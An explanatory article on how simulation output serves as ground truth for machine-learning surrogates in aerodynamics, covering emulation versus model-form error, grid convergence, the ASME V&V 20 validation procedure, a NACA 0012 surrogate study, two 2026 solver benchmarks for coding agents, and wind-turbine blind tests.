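# When the evaluation ground truth is itself a simulation

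## What does it mean to use a simulation as ground truth?

In machine learning, ground truth means the answers people check a model's output against. A person can label a photograph by looking at it, but nobody can see the air pressure at a million points around a wing. For physical systems, the answers therefore often come from a simulator, a computer program that solves a mathematical model of the system. Engineers run the simulator many times, train a neural network on most of the runs and test it on the rest. The network is a surrogate, a fast stand-in that reproduces the simulator's output. The reference, meaning the data the surrogate is compared with, is also output from the simulator.

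Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, describe simulations as data generators, training environments and evaluation platforms for AI. When one simulator supplies both the training data and the test, a high score shows that the surrogate agrees with the simulator. The score does not measure the simulator's own error.

### One wing, from the air to the score

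The drag on an airliner's wing is an example of a quantity of interest, the output on which a decision rests. Engineers measure drag in drag counts, where one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001, and an airliner in cruise has a few hundred counts. According to Morrison, Kleb and Vassberg, in *Observations on CFD Verification and Validation from the AIAA Drag Prediction Workshops*, industry's goal is to predict drag to within one count. At the workshops, teams compute the drag of the same aircraft with their own computational fluid dynamics (CFD) codes, which simulate flowing air or liquid.

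The Navier–Stokes equations describe airflow very well, but solving them down to the smallest eddy takes too much computing. Ansys' *Definition of Errors in CFD Simulations*, part of a software manual, gives this as the reason for using turbulence models. Most industrial codes instead solve for an averaged flow (the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes equations, or RANS) and replace the eddies with a few extra equations whose constants are fitted to experiments. Engineers often call this fitting calibration, though parameter tuning is a clearer name. Model-form error is the error that comes from a simulator's equations and assumptions, and it would remain even with perfect inputs and an infinitely fine grid. Morrison and colleagues describe a group that simulated a wing and fuselage with a common turbulence model and found a patch of separated flow, where the air stops following the surface,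 at the joint between the two. Adding one relation to the model made the patch vanish. At least one of the simulated flows is wrong, and the group had no measurement detailed enough to tell which.

The equations also need inputs, such as air speed, temperature and the shape of the wing, and doubt about their values is called input uncertainty. A model wing in a wind tunnel bends under load, and nobody knows the bent shape exactly beforehand. The organisers of the fourth and fifth workshops estimated it with a structural calculation, but camera measurements later helped show that the real shape was different. For the sixth workshop, they gave participants a wing already bent to suit each angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Tinoco, Brodersen and colleagues (2017), in *Summary of Data from the Sixth AIAA CFD Drag Prediction Workshop*, found that this greatly improved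 agreement with measured pressures. Many of the solutions still had the flow separating too early, so something other than the wing's shape was also wrong.

A computer cannot solve the averaged equations at every point in space, so it solves them approximately, on a grid of cells, by repeated correction. The difference between its answer and the exact solution of the same equations is numerical error. Vos and colleagues, in another study that Morrison and colleagues recount, computed the drag of one aircraft on six families of grids, using the same code and the same physics, including the turbulence model, in every run. The answers differed by about 20 counts when drag was calculated from pressure and friction over the aircraft's surface, and by about 7 when it was calculated from the flow further away.

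The program can also contain mistakes. Verification checks that a code solves its equations correctly, and it works best on simple cases with an agreed answer. The organisers of the fifth workshop included a test of turbulence models on a two-dimensional bump. It exposed a discrepancy in how at least one participant's code computed the distance to the nearest wall, which made the predicted friction inaccurate. Once the participant corrected the distance calculation, the prediction matched. Morrison and colleagues consider such differences almost impossible to find in a complex problem, where codes differ in many other ways.

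Validation compares a simulation with the real world. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, which NASA hosts, defines it as the process of determining how accurately a model represents the real world, from the perspective of its intended uses. The definition comes from a 1998 guide by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Accuracy is a matter of degree and depends on the use, so a code that is good enough for cruise may be useless near stall. To validate a wing simulation, engineers might compare its surface pressures with measurements from pressure-sensitive paint, a coating whose brightness under a lamp changes with air pressure. A code can pass verification and still do badly in validation, because a poor turbulence model remains poor even when it is programmed correctly.

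In *A Data Fusion Framework for Grounding Aerospace Surrogate Model*, Kulkarni, Vemula and colleagues (2026) trained a machine-learning surrogate on about 2,300 RANS runs of the Common Research Model, a NASA airliner shape that the workshops also use. Each run had a grid of roughly 30 million cells. Emulation error is the difference between a surrogate's output and its simulator's. Here it was very small, with an R² above 0.99 for lift, drag and pitching moment, meaning the surrogate accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the simulated values.

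The last step is the score. *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design* (2026) contains a typical definition, in which the drag error is the average over $N$ test cases of

$$\left|\hat C_D - C_D^{\text{CFD}}\right|,$$

the surrogate's drag coefficient minus the simulator's. The drag of a real wing appears nowhere in it. An average can also hide trouble inside the simulated world, since, as *Learned Warm Starts for Steady Transonic RANS Simulations of Wing* (2026) warns, good overall figures can conceal local errors at shocks and in separated wakes.

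Kulkarni and colleagues, who work for the company that made the training data, also compared their surrogate with paint measurements from a wind tunnel. At Mach 0.85 the pressures disagreed most near the suction peak (the region of lowest pressure, towards the front of the wing) and around the shock behind it, and the gap grew from the root of the wing to its tip. They name several possible causes. Every simulation assumed a rigid wing, but earlier measurements showed the tip of the tunnel model bending by about 25 millimetres and twisting by about half a degree. The turbulence model, the point where smooth flow turns turbulent, or conditions in the tunnel may also be responsible. The comparison cannot show which of these caused the disagreement. It also covers pressure and not drag, so the simulator's error in drag counts remains unknown, even though the surrogate's drag score was nearly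 perfect.

Usage of the term "model form error" still varies, although ASME, the American engineers' society, issued a standard in 2022, *Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Terminology in Computational Modeling and Simulation*. *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (Tootchi and Du, 2025) uses the term for the difference between a surrogate and the simulator behind it, which is emulation error. A reader could easily conclude that the paper also accounts for error in the turbulence model, or its equivalent in another field, but its method takes the simulator as correct.

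### Why engineers train on simulations anyway

Kulkarni and colleagues had wind tunnel data for one aircraft under 18 conditions, covering nine angles at each of two speeds. Their simulations varied seven features of the aircraft's shape as well as the flight conditions. A network cannot learn how drag changes with sweep or twist from measurements of a single shape, and building a few thousand tunnel models is not feasible.

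Instruments also record less than a simulation does. Pressure taps measure only at points. Pressure-sensitive paint covers most of a surface, except edges and joints the cameras can't see, but it doesn't measure the air above the surface. The NPARC Alliance's *Overview of CFD Verification and Validation* points out that CFD provides detail on the entire flow field that experimental methods cannot. Simulation is therefore almost the only source of training data for a network that predicts velocity everywhere around a wing.

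Other fields use simulations for reasons similar to those in aerodynamics, and also because real data can be dangerous to collect or rare. In *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, Liu and David (2026) list cost, privacy and hazard among the barriers to collecting real data. They give the example of a driving simulator that researchers used to make labelled pictures of street objects too rare in ordinary footage, such as fire hydrants. They also note that simulators leave out friction, noise or sensor delay, and that a model trained on a simulator inherits these omissions.

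In *Compute-optimal data scaling for neural surrogates via multi-fidelity training* (2026), the finest set of simulated flows past two-dimensional airfoils, which are only cross-sections of a wing, took about 13,580 processor-core hours. Surrogates are appealing because, by contrast, they answer in seconds. Researchers usually test them against simulations because they can hold back a tenth of the runs they already have, whereas a wind-tunnel campaign needs a new budget.

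A better argument for trusting an imperfect simulator is that it may still predict differences well. A designer who changes a wing often wants to know whether drag went up or down. If the simulator is wrong by about the same amount before and after the change, subtracting one result from the other removes much of the error. The NPARC Alliance therefore expects computed increments to be more accurate than absolute values. The errors don't cancel when the change moves the wing into a regime, such as separated flow, where the simulator has different errors.

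### What counts as a reference

An exact solution is the cleanest reference, but few realistic problems have one. Mathematicians get around this by manufacturing the solution, which means choosing a solution first and then deriving the problem it solves. Suppose a code solves $-u''(x) = f(x)$ between 0 and 1, with $u$ fixed at both ends. If we choose $u = \sin(\pi x)$, differentiating twice gives $f = \pi^2 \sin(\pi x)$, and $u$ is zero at both ends. When the code runs with that $f$ and those end values, any difference between its output and $\sin(\pi x)$ is the code's error. The method also works for much more complicated equations, and the solution need not resemble anything in nature. It verifies that the code solves the equation correctly, but doesn't test whether the equation describes a real object.

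When no formula is available, a finer run of the same code can serve as ground truth. Morrison and colleagues illustrate this with flow through a widening pipe, where some of the fluid reverses direction. Turgeon and colleagues computed the length of the reversed region with several numerical schemes in one code. On coarse grids the answers differed widely, and some schemes produced no reversed region at all. On the finest grid they all agreed. This agreement shows that the numerical error is small, but every run used the same turbulence model, so the length could still be wrong for a real pipe.

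Most surrogates face an easier test, in which they are compared with further runs from the code and settings that produced their training data. A recent example is *Ground-Wing* (2026), a set of RANS solutions for a racing-style wing close to the ground, on which six surrogates have been benchmarked. The test runs use no finer a grid and no better physics than the training runs. If the simulator puts a shock in the wrong place, a surrogate scores better by reproducing that error than by predicting the correct position.

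Weather models often have a mixed reference called reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that blends a forecast model with observations.

Only measurement can expose model-form error, but measurements have their own problems. Morrison and colleagues warn that tunnel data are not necessarily the "correct" result for the workshop calculations, which put the aircraft in open air with fully turbulent flow. The tunnel model sat on a mount between walls, and its wing bent. When Rivers and colleagues added the mount and the true wing shape to the simulation, computed lift and drag moved much closer to the data. The position of a measurement can also be uncertain. Kulkarni and colleagues had to work out where on the wing each paint reading belonged. When they skipped that step, the R² of a simple prediction that interpolated between neighbouring tunnel conditions fell by 0.10 to 0.16.

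### Two benchmarks from 2026

*PDEAgent-Bench* (Hang, Yashengjiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model or coding agent can write programs that solve partial differential equations. It has 645 problems, each giving an equation with its domain and boundary conditions. When a problem comes from a formula, the reference is that formula sampled on the test grid. Otherwise, the reference is computed with finer meshes, higher-order methods and stricter tolerances. A separate baseline solver is used to set the pass thresholds. A submission passes if its relative error is at most ten times the baseline's (or one in a million, if that is larger) and it finishes within three times the baseline's running time. The best model in the main single-attempt test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 54.1% of the problems.

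A simulation is a good ground truth here because the task is to solve a stated equation, and a careful enough run can come close to the solution. The results aren't compared with a physical system such as a wing or pipe, so there is no model-form error. One weak point is that the reference and the baseline could share a mistake, such as a wrongly coded boundary condition. The baseline's error would then look small, the pass mark would tighten, and a correct program would fail.

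*CAE-Bench* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to engineering practice. An agent writes a solver using a few public cases, and the testers then run it on shapes, materials and boundary conditions that those cases did not include. The benchmark has 80 tasks with 630 cases. The references come from formulas, manufactured solutions, an older dataset called PDEBench and several simulation codes, including the widely used OpenFOAM. One task needed a steady solution for flow through a porous material, but PDEBench had stored only states at finite times, so Zhou and colleagues recomputed it. They publish records of how they made each reference, but they say that not every reference has had independent numerical verification, and they do not guarantee that all of the reference data are credible enough.

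Under their scoring rule, a case earns full marks if the combined error against the reference is 5% or less and nothing if it is 10% or more, with a sliding scale between. If a reference came from too coarse a grid and is 10% away from the exact solution, an agent that solves the equations perfectly scores zero. An agent that happens to pick the same open-source code and a similar grid, which the rules allow, could reproduce the reference's error and score full marks.

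GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer, averaged 87 out of 100 on the tasks that prescribe an equation and 41 on the fluid-mechanics tasks. For the OpenAI models, most of the cases that scored zero ran to completion but failed the comparison with the reference. Fluid mechanics is hard, and most of those failures are probably the models' errors, but some may come from errors in the references. The scores alone don't distinguish the two.

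## How is a simulation's error measured, and how much does a trained model inherit?

For a surrogate, a line of algebra separates its own mistakes from the simulator's. Let $M$ be the surrogate's prediction of a quantity of interest, $S$ the simulator's value for the same case and $R$ the value in the real world. Then

$$M - R = (M - S) + (S - R).$$

The identity needs no assumptions, since it only adds and subtracts $S$. The term $M - S$ is emulation error, and $S - R$ is the simulator's error, which combines model-form error, numerical error and the effect of wrong inputs. An ordinary test score measures only $M - S$, however many simulations it includes.

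Suppose a real wing has a drag of 250 counts, the simulator computes 262 and the surrogate predicts 261. The simulator's error is +12 counts and the emulation error is −1, so the surrogate is 11 counts too high. Halving the emulation error would move the prediction to 261.5, slightly further from the real wing. The emulation error can make the surrogate more or less accurate than the simulator, but never by more than its own size. Over many cases, if the emulation error is unrelated to the simulator's error, their mean squares add. If the simulator has a typical error of 10 counts and the surrogate copies it to within a typical 1 count, the surrogate's typical error is $\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2} \approx 10.05$ counts, compared with 10 for a surrogate that copies the simulator exactly.

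In *Surrogate Modeling of High-Order Physics-Based Fluid Modeling Tools*, Magina, Tallman and Zacharias trained a neural network on 250 RANS solutions for a family of airfoils. They write that such a surrogate, once "trained and validated", could give "CFD quality predictions" with five to six orders of magnitude less computing. "CFD quality" is accurate, since the surrogate also learns CFD's errors. "Validated" could mislead, because in machine learning it usually means checked on held-out examples, which may themselves be simulations.

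Engineers usually measure $S - R$ in two stages. They first estimate the numerical error, which requires only more computing, and then compare the simulation with an experiment to see how much error remains.

### Numerical error

The manufactured problem from the previous section, $-u'' = \pi^2 \sin(\pi x)$ with the exact answer $\sin(\pi x)$, can also show how fast a code's error shrinks as its grid gets finer. A simple solver divides the line into equal steps of length $h$ and replaces $u''$ at each grid point with $(u_{i-1} - 2u_i + u_{i+1})/h^2$. At the midpoint, where the exact answer is 1, the solver's answer is too high by 0.053 with 4 steps, by 0.0130 with 8 and by 0.0032 with 16. Halving $h$ divides the error by about four.

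The error of a sound scheme on a fine grid is roughly $C h^p$, where $C$ is a constant and $p$ is the order of accuracy. Here $p$ is 2, as theory predicts for this scheme. If the programmer had mistyped the factor $1/h^2$ by 1%, the error would have settled at about 0.01 however fine the grid. An observed order that matches the theoretical one is therefore good evidence that the code solves its equations. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (V&V 20, 2009) includes a worked example of this test, with a manufactured solution in an appendix.

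The theoretical order depends on the method and on the flow. According to *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, a calculation with linear shell elements should show an order of 1, and a second-order fluid solver should show an order of 2 if the flow is smooth and develops no shock. Refining the grid eventually stops helping because computers store numbers with finitely many digits, and on extremely fine grids the accumulated rounding error exceeds the error that refinement removes.

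That test checks the code on a problem that a formula can solve. It doesn't measure the numerical error in a calculation of a real wing, where no formula exists. To estimate that error, engineers run the same case on three grids and compare the results.

Call the answers on the fine, medium and coarse grids $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, and let each grid's spacing be $r$ times that of the next finer one. If the answer at spacing $h$ is $f_0 + C h^p$, with $f_0$ the exact solution and $h$ the spacing of the fine grid, then

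$$f_2 - f_1 = C h^p (r^p - 1), \qquad f_3 - f_2 = r^p\, C h^p (r^p - 1).$$

Dividing one difference by the other leaves $r^p$, so the observed order is

$$p = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{f_3 - f_2}{f_2 - f_1}\right)}{\ln r}.$$

The unknown exact solution has dropped out. Rearranging the equation for $f_2 - f_1$ also gives the error that remains on the fine grid, $C h^p = (f_2 - f_1)/(r^p - 1)$. The grid convergence index (GCI), which the engineer Patrick Roache devised, is the size of that remaining error times a safety factor $F_s$:

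$$\text{GCI} = F_s\,\frac{|f_2 - f_1|}{r^p - 1}.$$

Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024), in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions*, set $F_s$ to 1.25 when the observed order is within 10% of the theoretical order and to 3 otherwise. The table applies their rule to two invented drag calculations, with drag in counts. Both use a second-order code and halve the grid spacing at each refinement.

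| | Coarse | Medium | Fine | Observed order | Remaining error | $F_s$ | GCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation A | 94 | 86 | 84 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Calculation B | 93 | 87 | 84 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Both give 84 counts on the fine grid. A report that quoted only the final number would hide a tenfold difference in numerical uncertainty.

Real sequences are often less tidy. Answers of 94, 86 and 88 have differences of opposite sign, so the formula would require the logarithm of a negative number. Answers of 94, 86 and 85.9 give an observed order above 6, which is implausibly high for a second-order code and would shrink the estimated error to almost nothing. To guard against such problems, Kirsch and colleagues keep the order between 0.5 and 2.

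The grid convergence index (GCI) leaves out the turbulence model's error, so a result can have a GCI of a tenth of a drag count and still differ from the real wing's drag by 12 counts.

### Comparing with an experiment

V&V 20 sets out a procedure for comparing a simulation with measurements. Hugh Coleman's *An Overview of ASME V&V 20* traces the idea to a US Navy programme, run from 1996 to 2000 to find out whether engineers could use RANS codes with confidence to design the next generation of ships. The programme towed ship models in three tanks in the United States and Italy, and had two codes run by their developers and by other groups. Coleman, who later chaired the ASME committee, and his colleague Fred Stern took their approach from how experimenters treat measurement uncertainty.

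V&V 20 defines an error as a signed difference from the true value, and an uncertainty as an estimate of an interval that should contain the error. Earlier guides for simulations reserved "error" for a recognisable deficiency and "uncertainty" for one that came from lack of knowledge. An unsuspected flaw in a turbulence model is an error in V&V 20's sense, though nobody knows its size.

Let $T$ be the true value in the experiment as the experimenters actually ran it, with its walls and mounts. The simulation result $S$ differs from $T$ by the model-form error, the error due to wrong inputs and the numerical error. The measured value $D$ differs from $T$ by the experimental error. So

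$$S = T + \delta_{\text{model}} + \delta_{\text{input}} + \delta_{\text{num}}, \qquad D = T + \delta_D.$$

Subtracting gives the comparison error $E$:

$$E = S - D = \delta_{\text{model}} + (\delta_{\text{input}} + \delta_{\text{num}} - \delta_D).$$

The unknown truth cancels, leaving on the left a number that anyone can compute. Nobody knows the three errors in the bracket, but engineers can estimate how large each is likely to be. If those errors are independent, their uncertainties combine as a root sum of squares, which is the validation uncertainty:

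$$U_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{U_{\text{num}}^2 + U_{\text{input}}^2 + U_D^2}.$$

The model-form error should lie between $E - U_{\text{val}}$ and $E + U_{\text{val}}$, where $U_{\text{val}}$ is the half-width of an interval at a chosen confidence level, typically 95%. If the errors follow a bell curve, $U_{\text{val}}$ at the 95% level is about two standard deviations.

If a wind tunnel measured 79 counts for calculation A in the table, with an experimental uncertainty of 2 and an input uncertainty of 1, the comparison error would be +5. The validation uncertainty would be $\sqrt{0.83^2 + 1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.4$, so the model-form error would be between 2.6 and 7.4 counts. The turbulence model, or some other assumption, would be making the drag too high.

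Calculation B also gives 84 counts, so $E$ is still +5. Its numerical uncertainty of 9 raises $U_{\text{val}}$ to about 9.3, and the interval now runs from −4.3 to +14.3, so the model-form error could be zero. Both calculations use the same physics and give the same result, but only the poorer one agrees with experiment to within uncertainty, because its uncertainty is larger. Such agreement is not evidence of accuracy when the uncertainty is large.

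Coleman therefore advises that if $E$ is much larger than the validation uncertainty, the model-form error is probably close to $E$. If $E$ is smaller than that uncertainty, the model-form error is probably no larger than the other errors combined, and the comparison can't resolve it. *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) stresses that the procedure estimates the model's error and is not a pass/fail test. Whether an error of that size is acceptable is a separate decision.

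The V&V 20 error estimate applies to one scalar variable at one validation point, under the conditions of an actual experiment. Validating a drag model at thirty combinations of speed and angle therefore takes thirty comparisons, and V&V 20 does not extend the results to a combination that nobody has measured.

Input uncertainty takes the most work to estimate. One way is to work out how much the result changes with each input, multiply by the uncertainty in that input, and combine the products as a root sum of squares. For example, the lift coefficient of a typical airfoil rises by roughly 0.1 for every degree of angle of attack, so an uncertainty of 0.05 degrees in the angle alone makes the lift coefficient uncertain by about 0.005. Another way is to run the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges and measure the spread. This is often impractical when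 each run takes a lot of computing time, but surrogates can help. Chowdhary, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating hypersonic turbulence flow models with the HIFiRE-1 experiment*, built surrogates for this kind of work, which would otherwise require many runs of the full model. The emulation error then becomes part of the estimate of the simulator's own uncertainty.

The experimental value can itself depend on a model. In one case in V&V 20, the quantity of interest is the heat flowing into the wall of a combustion duct. The experimenters can only record the temperature on the outside of the wall, so they use a second model to calculate the heat flow from it. The simulation and the experiment can also share an error. If the simulation takes its inlet temperature from the same thermometer that the experimenters use to compute their result, the errors are no longer independent, and Coleman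 notes that a more complicated formula must replace the root sum of squares.

V&V 20's main example is a finned-tube heat exchanger, a pipe with metal fins that help it shed heat. The standard estimates the model-form error in the total heat transfer, then repeats the procedure with a revised model that accounts for how easily heat crosses the joint between fin and tube. The procedure can be useful even without a pass mark, because an error interval that clearly excludes zero is a reason to look for missing physics.

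### A small network and a well-known airfoil

Kirsch and colleagues extended the procedure from the simulator to the surrogate. They studied the NACA 0012, a symmetric airfoil about 12% as thick as it is long, for which NASA maintains a test case with grids, flow conditions and measured data. They simulated a two-dimensional slice of the flow with RANS and a common turbulence model, on grids of 240,000, 960,000 and 3.84 million cells. The simulations covered angles of attack from −10 to 10 degrees and Reynolds numbers of 2, 6 and 8.95 million. The Reynolds number is a measure of the air's inertia relative to its viscosity. It increases with speed and wing size, and it affects the amount of friction.

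The surrogate was a small neural network that predicts the lift and drag coefficients from the Reynolds number and the angle of attack. It trains in under twenty seconds. It was tested with three rounds of ten-fold cross-validation. Each round split the simulations into ten groups, trained the network on nine and tested it on the tenth, and rotated until every group had served as the test set.

*Effects of Independent Variation of Mach and Reynolds Numbers* (Ladson, 1988) reports the measurements, from tests that NASA ran in late 1975. Ladson glued strips of grit near the front of the airfoil to make the thin layer of air along the surface turn turbulent there. On a smooth airfoil, the flow stays orderly for longer and drag is lower. Most RANS calculations assume turbulence from the start, so data from a gritted airfoil make a fairer comparison.

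| | Lift coefficient | Drag coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Network against simulations (cross-validation) | 0.00057 | 0.00022 |
| Repeat measurements in the tunnel agreed to within | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| Numerical uncertainty of the simulations (GCI), over most of the range | below 0.01 | below 0.001 |
| Network against experiment, over most of the range | below 20% | below 20% |

For lift, the emulation error is about a seventh of the tunnel's repeatability. Further training could improve the cross-validation score, but measurements in this tunnel couldn't have detected the improvement. For drag, the emulation error is 0.00022, or about two counts, which is the same as the repeatability of the measurements and twice the industry's one-count goal. But in places, the simulations' numerical uncertainty in drag was several times larger than the emulation error.

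Kirsch and colleagues extended V&V 20 by adding a term for the surrogate:

$$U_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{U_{\text{num}}^2 + U_{\text{input}}^2 + U_D^2 + U_{\text{surr}}^2}.$$

To estimate $U_{\text{surr}}$, they trained the network 100 times and collected its predictions, usually three to seven at each angle. $U_{\text{surr}}$ is the gap between the largest prediction and the average. It was below 10% of the average except for one drag value and for lift near zero angle, where lift is almost zero and even a small gap is a large percentage.

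They then compared both the simulations and the surrogate with Ladson's data. Over most of the range the surrogate's error was below 20%, again apart from lift near zero angle. At most points the error was larger than the validation uncertainty, so it was distinguishable from zero. The surrogate's error followed the simulator's closely from angle to angle. At some angles the surrogate did a little better than the simulations, because its small deviations from them happened to bring it closer to the data. In the slides for their talk, *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction* (2024), they conclude that "most error was inherited" from the simulator.

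They also tested the network at a Reynolds number of 4 million, where Ladson had measurements but they had run no simulations. The error against experiment was about the same as at the Reynolds numbers in the training data, so the network interpolates well and reproduces the simulator's error even at conditions they had not simulated.

When Kirsch and colleagues drew uncertainty bands around the surrogate's predictions, most of the measurements fell outside them. This doesn't contradict V&V 20, because the validation uncertainty is the uncertainty in the comparison error, not the range in which the real lift or drag should lie. If that error is clearly 10%, a narrow band around the uncorrected prediction should miss the data. A band meant to contain the real value must either be shifted by the known bias, a correction that Kirsch and colleagues suggest for future work, or be wide enough to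 include it.

### How solid is the result?

The study's most robust claim is that the surrogate inherited most of its error. Both predictions are compared with the same measurements, so subtracting the simulator's error, $S - D$, from the surrogate's, $M - D$, leaves $M - S$, and any mistake in the measurements cancels. Even if Ladson's data were badly off, the surrogate's predictions would still be far closer to the simulator's than either is to the data.

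It is harder to say how much of the disagreement comes from the turbulence model. Kirsch and colleagues left out input uncertainty for lack of time and resources, and they acknowledge that it could be significant. One input was the turbulence in the oncoming air, which they set to 5% of the air speed. Ladson reported that the tunnel's turbulence level was unknown at the time of his tests and had probably risen since the 1940s, because the heat exchanger had repeatedly frozen and the screens that smooth the air had deteriorated. Still, 5% looks high for the Low-Turbulence Pressure Tunnel, even in worn condition.

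The distance from the airfoil to the edge of the simulated air is another possible source of error. Kirsch and colleagues placed the edge more than 10 chord lengths away (a chord is the airfoil's length from front to back). In NASA's grids for this airfoil, it is almost 500 chords away. *2D NACA 0012 Airfoil Validation Case*, from the Turbulence Modeling Resource, explains that a nearer boundary can affect lift and drag, particularly when lift is high, unless the simulation includes a special correction. The boundary stays in the same place on all three grids, so refining the grid doesn't expose this error and the GCI doesn't include it.

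The grids may not have been fine enough for the GCI to work as intended. On average, predictions on the 240,000-cell and 960,000-cell grids differed by less than 5%, and Kirsch and colleagues report a difference of similar size between the 960,000-cell and 3.84-million-cell grids. In a well-behaved second-order calculation, the second difference would be about a quarter of the first. A likely reason for the discrepancy is that the coarsest grid couldn't resolve the thin layer of air next to the surface. The larger safety factor is meant for such cases and may have been large enough here. In a test case, a newer four-grid tool from Sandia National Laboratories gave smaller numerical uncertainties than the GCI.

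The estimate of experimental uncertainty is probably too small. Ladson gave no overall figure, so Kirsch and colleagues used the spread between repeat measurements. Those repeats were all made at zero angle of attack, in one tunnel, with one model, so their spread doesn't include any error that was the same every time. Ladson's report gives a hint of how large such errors might be. With grit on the airfoil, his lowest drag values were about 0.001 below those from an earlier campaign in the same tunnel, a difference five times the repeatability. He suggests that the density of the grit may have differed. Every published coefficient also includes a correction of about 2% for the tunnel walls, so the measured reference is itself partly calculated.

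The size of $U_D$ matters more for drag than for lift. If the drag coefficient is 0.010, a 10% error is 0.001, no bigger than the gap between the two campaigns. An error that looks distinguishable from zero with a $U_D$ of 0.0002 might not be with a $U_D$ of 0.001. Lift at higher angles is safer because a 5% error on a lift coefficient of 1 is 0.05, more than ten times the repeatability.

McCroskey (1987), in *A critical assessment of wind tunnel results for the NACA 0012 airfoil*, compared results from more than 40 wind tunnels and found that no single experiment gave a complete set of reliable data, although one was better than the rest in many respects. He concluded that the combined results identify the airfoil's behaviour with reasonable confidence. NASA's curators add that a truly two-dimensional flow is extremely difficult to achieve in a tunnel, especially near stall. The NACA 0012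 is one of the simplest shapes in aerodynamics, and few of the objects that people train surrogates on have been tested in as many tunnels.

The surrogate term, $U_{\text{surr}}$, also misses some errors because it measures only how much the network's predictions vary between training runs. If all 100 networks smooth over the same kink in the drag curve and predict drag 3 counts too low there, their predictions match and $U_{\text{surr}}$ is close to zero. Cross-validation can detect this shared bias if the held-out simulations include the kink, but it averages the error over the whole range, which may make the bias look small. Neither $U_{\text{surr}}$ nor cross-validation can detect the simulator's own error.

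Finally, the study covers only the easy part of the airfoil's range of angles. Kirsch and colleagues stopped at 10 degrees because beyond that the flow approaches separation and lift no longer rises in a straight line. Near 15 degrees, some of their simulations did not converge. Leaving those cases out was sensible, since a surrogate shouldn't learn from unconverged runs. But a RANS simulator is likely to be at its worst in separated flow, so the "below 20%" error applies only to the region where the simulator works. They also chose the turbulence model because it did better than another in a preliminary comparison, so the reported error is for the better of the two.

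In a follow-up, *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2025) covered a much wider range of conditions, varying Mach number as well as Reynolds number and angle of attack. They compared the network's performance near the edges of its training range with its performance further inside, and fitted a regression to the validation error. They then tested the regression's error estimates at several points they had held back. An engineer who could predict the comparison error this way could estimate it for conditions that no wind tunnel has covered, which V&V 20 alone does not allow. The simulator's makers and users want such estimates too, and ASME's *Final Program* (2025) for its verification and validation symposium lists a paper on estimating modelling errors "at an application point", with Dowding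 and Eça among its authors. An ASME subcommittee is still working on a framework for machine-learning models, according to *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*.

This kind of regression can learn the simulator's error only from points where experiments exist. In the 2024 study, those points lay between −4 and 10 degrees, and a curve fitted to them can't be used to predict how the turbulence model behaves once the flow separates.

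## What do comparisons between independent codes show?

Engineers often have no measurement for the conditions they care about, but they can still compare the answers from several simulators. In a code comparison, the organisers specify a problem, such as a wing at a given speed, and each team solves it with its own program. The results show how closely the programs agree, though without a measurement they can't show whether the answers are right.

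A blind test also compares the codes with a measurement. The organisers run an experiment and publish every input a simulation needs, but withhold the results until the teams have submitted their predictions. This matters because a simulator has many settings, and a modeller who knows the answer may stop adjusting them once the output looks right. A blind test is also closer to how designers work, because the designer of a new machine has no measured results to look at.

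### A turbine in a NASA wind tunnel

Wind energy researchers held one of the best-known blind tests in 2000. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) mounted a two-bladed turbine with a 10-metre rotor in the world's largest wind tunnel, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The tunnel supplied a steady, uniform wind, so gusts could not explain a bad prediction as they could have outdoors. Simms, Schreck and colleagues (2001), in *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel*, compared the measurements with predictions from nearly twenty teams. The teams knew the shape of the blades and had lift and drag measurements for the airfoil.

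Many of the teams used blade element momentum (BEM) codes, the industry's standard tool. A BEM code cuts the blade into strips, looks up the lift and drag of each strip in a table, and balances the force on the blades against the momentum the wind loses. Other teams used more elaborate methods, up to full CFD. The table gives the lowest and highest predictions as a percentage of the measured value.

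| | Attached flow | Stalled flow |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 25% to 175% | 30% to 275% |
| Blade bending load | 85% to 150% | 60% to 125% |

The attached-flow case was about as easy as a turbine test can be, with a steady wind blowing straight at the rotor, yet the highest power prediction was seven times the lowest. In stall, where the air separates from the blades, the highest was nine times the lowest. Power is harder to predict than bending because it comes from the small part of the force that turns the rotor, while bending comes mainly from the much larger part that pushes the blades downwind.

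Part of the spread in stall probably came from the lift tables. Experimenters measure lift on wing sections that don't rotate, but rotation delays separation on the inner part of a blade, and modellers correct for this in different ways. The Danish laboratory Risø entered a Navier–Stokes code called EllipSys3D, which computes the flow around the blade directly instead of using lift tables. Its predictions came close to the measurements in many conditions, as Sørensen, Michelsen and Schreck (2002) describe in *Navier–Stokes Predictions of the NREL Phase VI Rotor*. The spread among the codes was therefore much larger than EllipSys3D's error in those conditions, but nobody could have known that from the predictions alone.

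### What has narrowed since

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology has run a series of blind tests with small turbines in its wind tunnel. Bartl and Sætran (2017), in *Blind test comparison of the performance and wake flow*, report the fourth, from October 2015. Five groups predicted the power of two turbines with rotors about 0.9 metres across, one in the other's wake. In smooth air, predictions for the front turbine were within about 7% of the measured power. Bartl and Sætran report that predictions for the rear turbine ranged from 25% too low to 30% too high, compared with a scatter of more than 100% in earlier tests. However, one group's predicted power coefficient for the rear turbine is listed as 0.244, which is outside this range at 68% above the measured 0.145.

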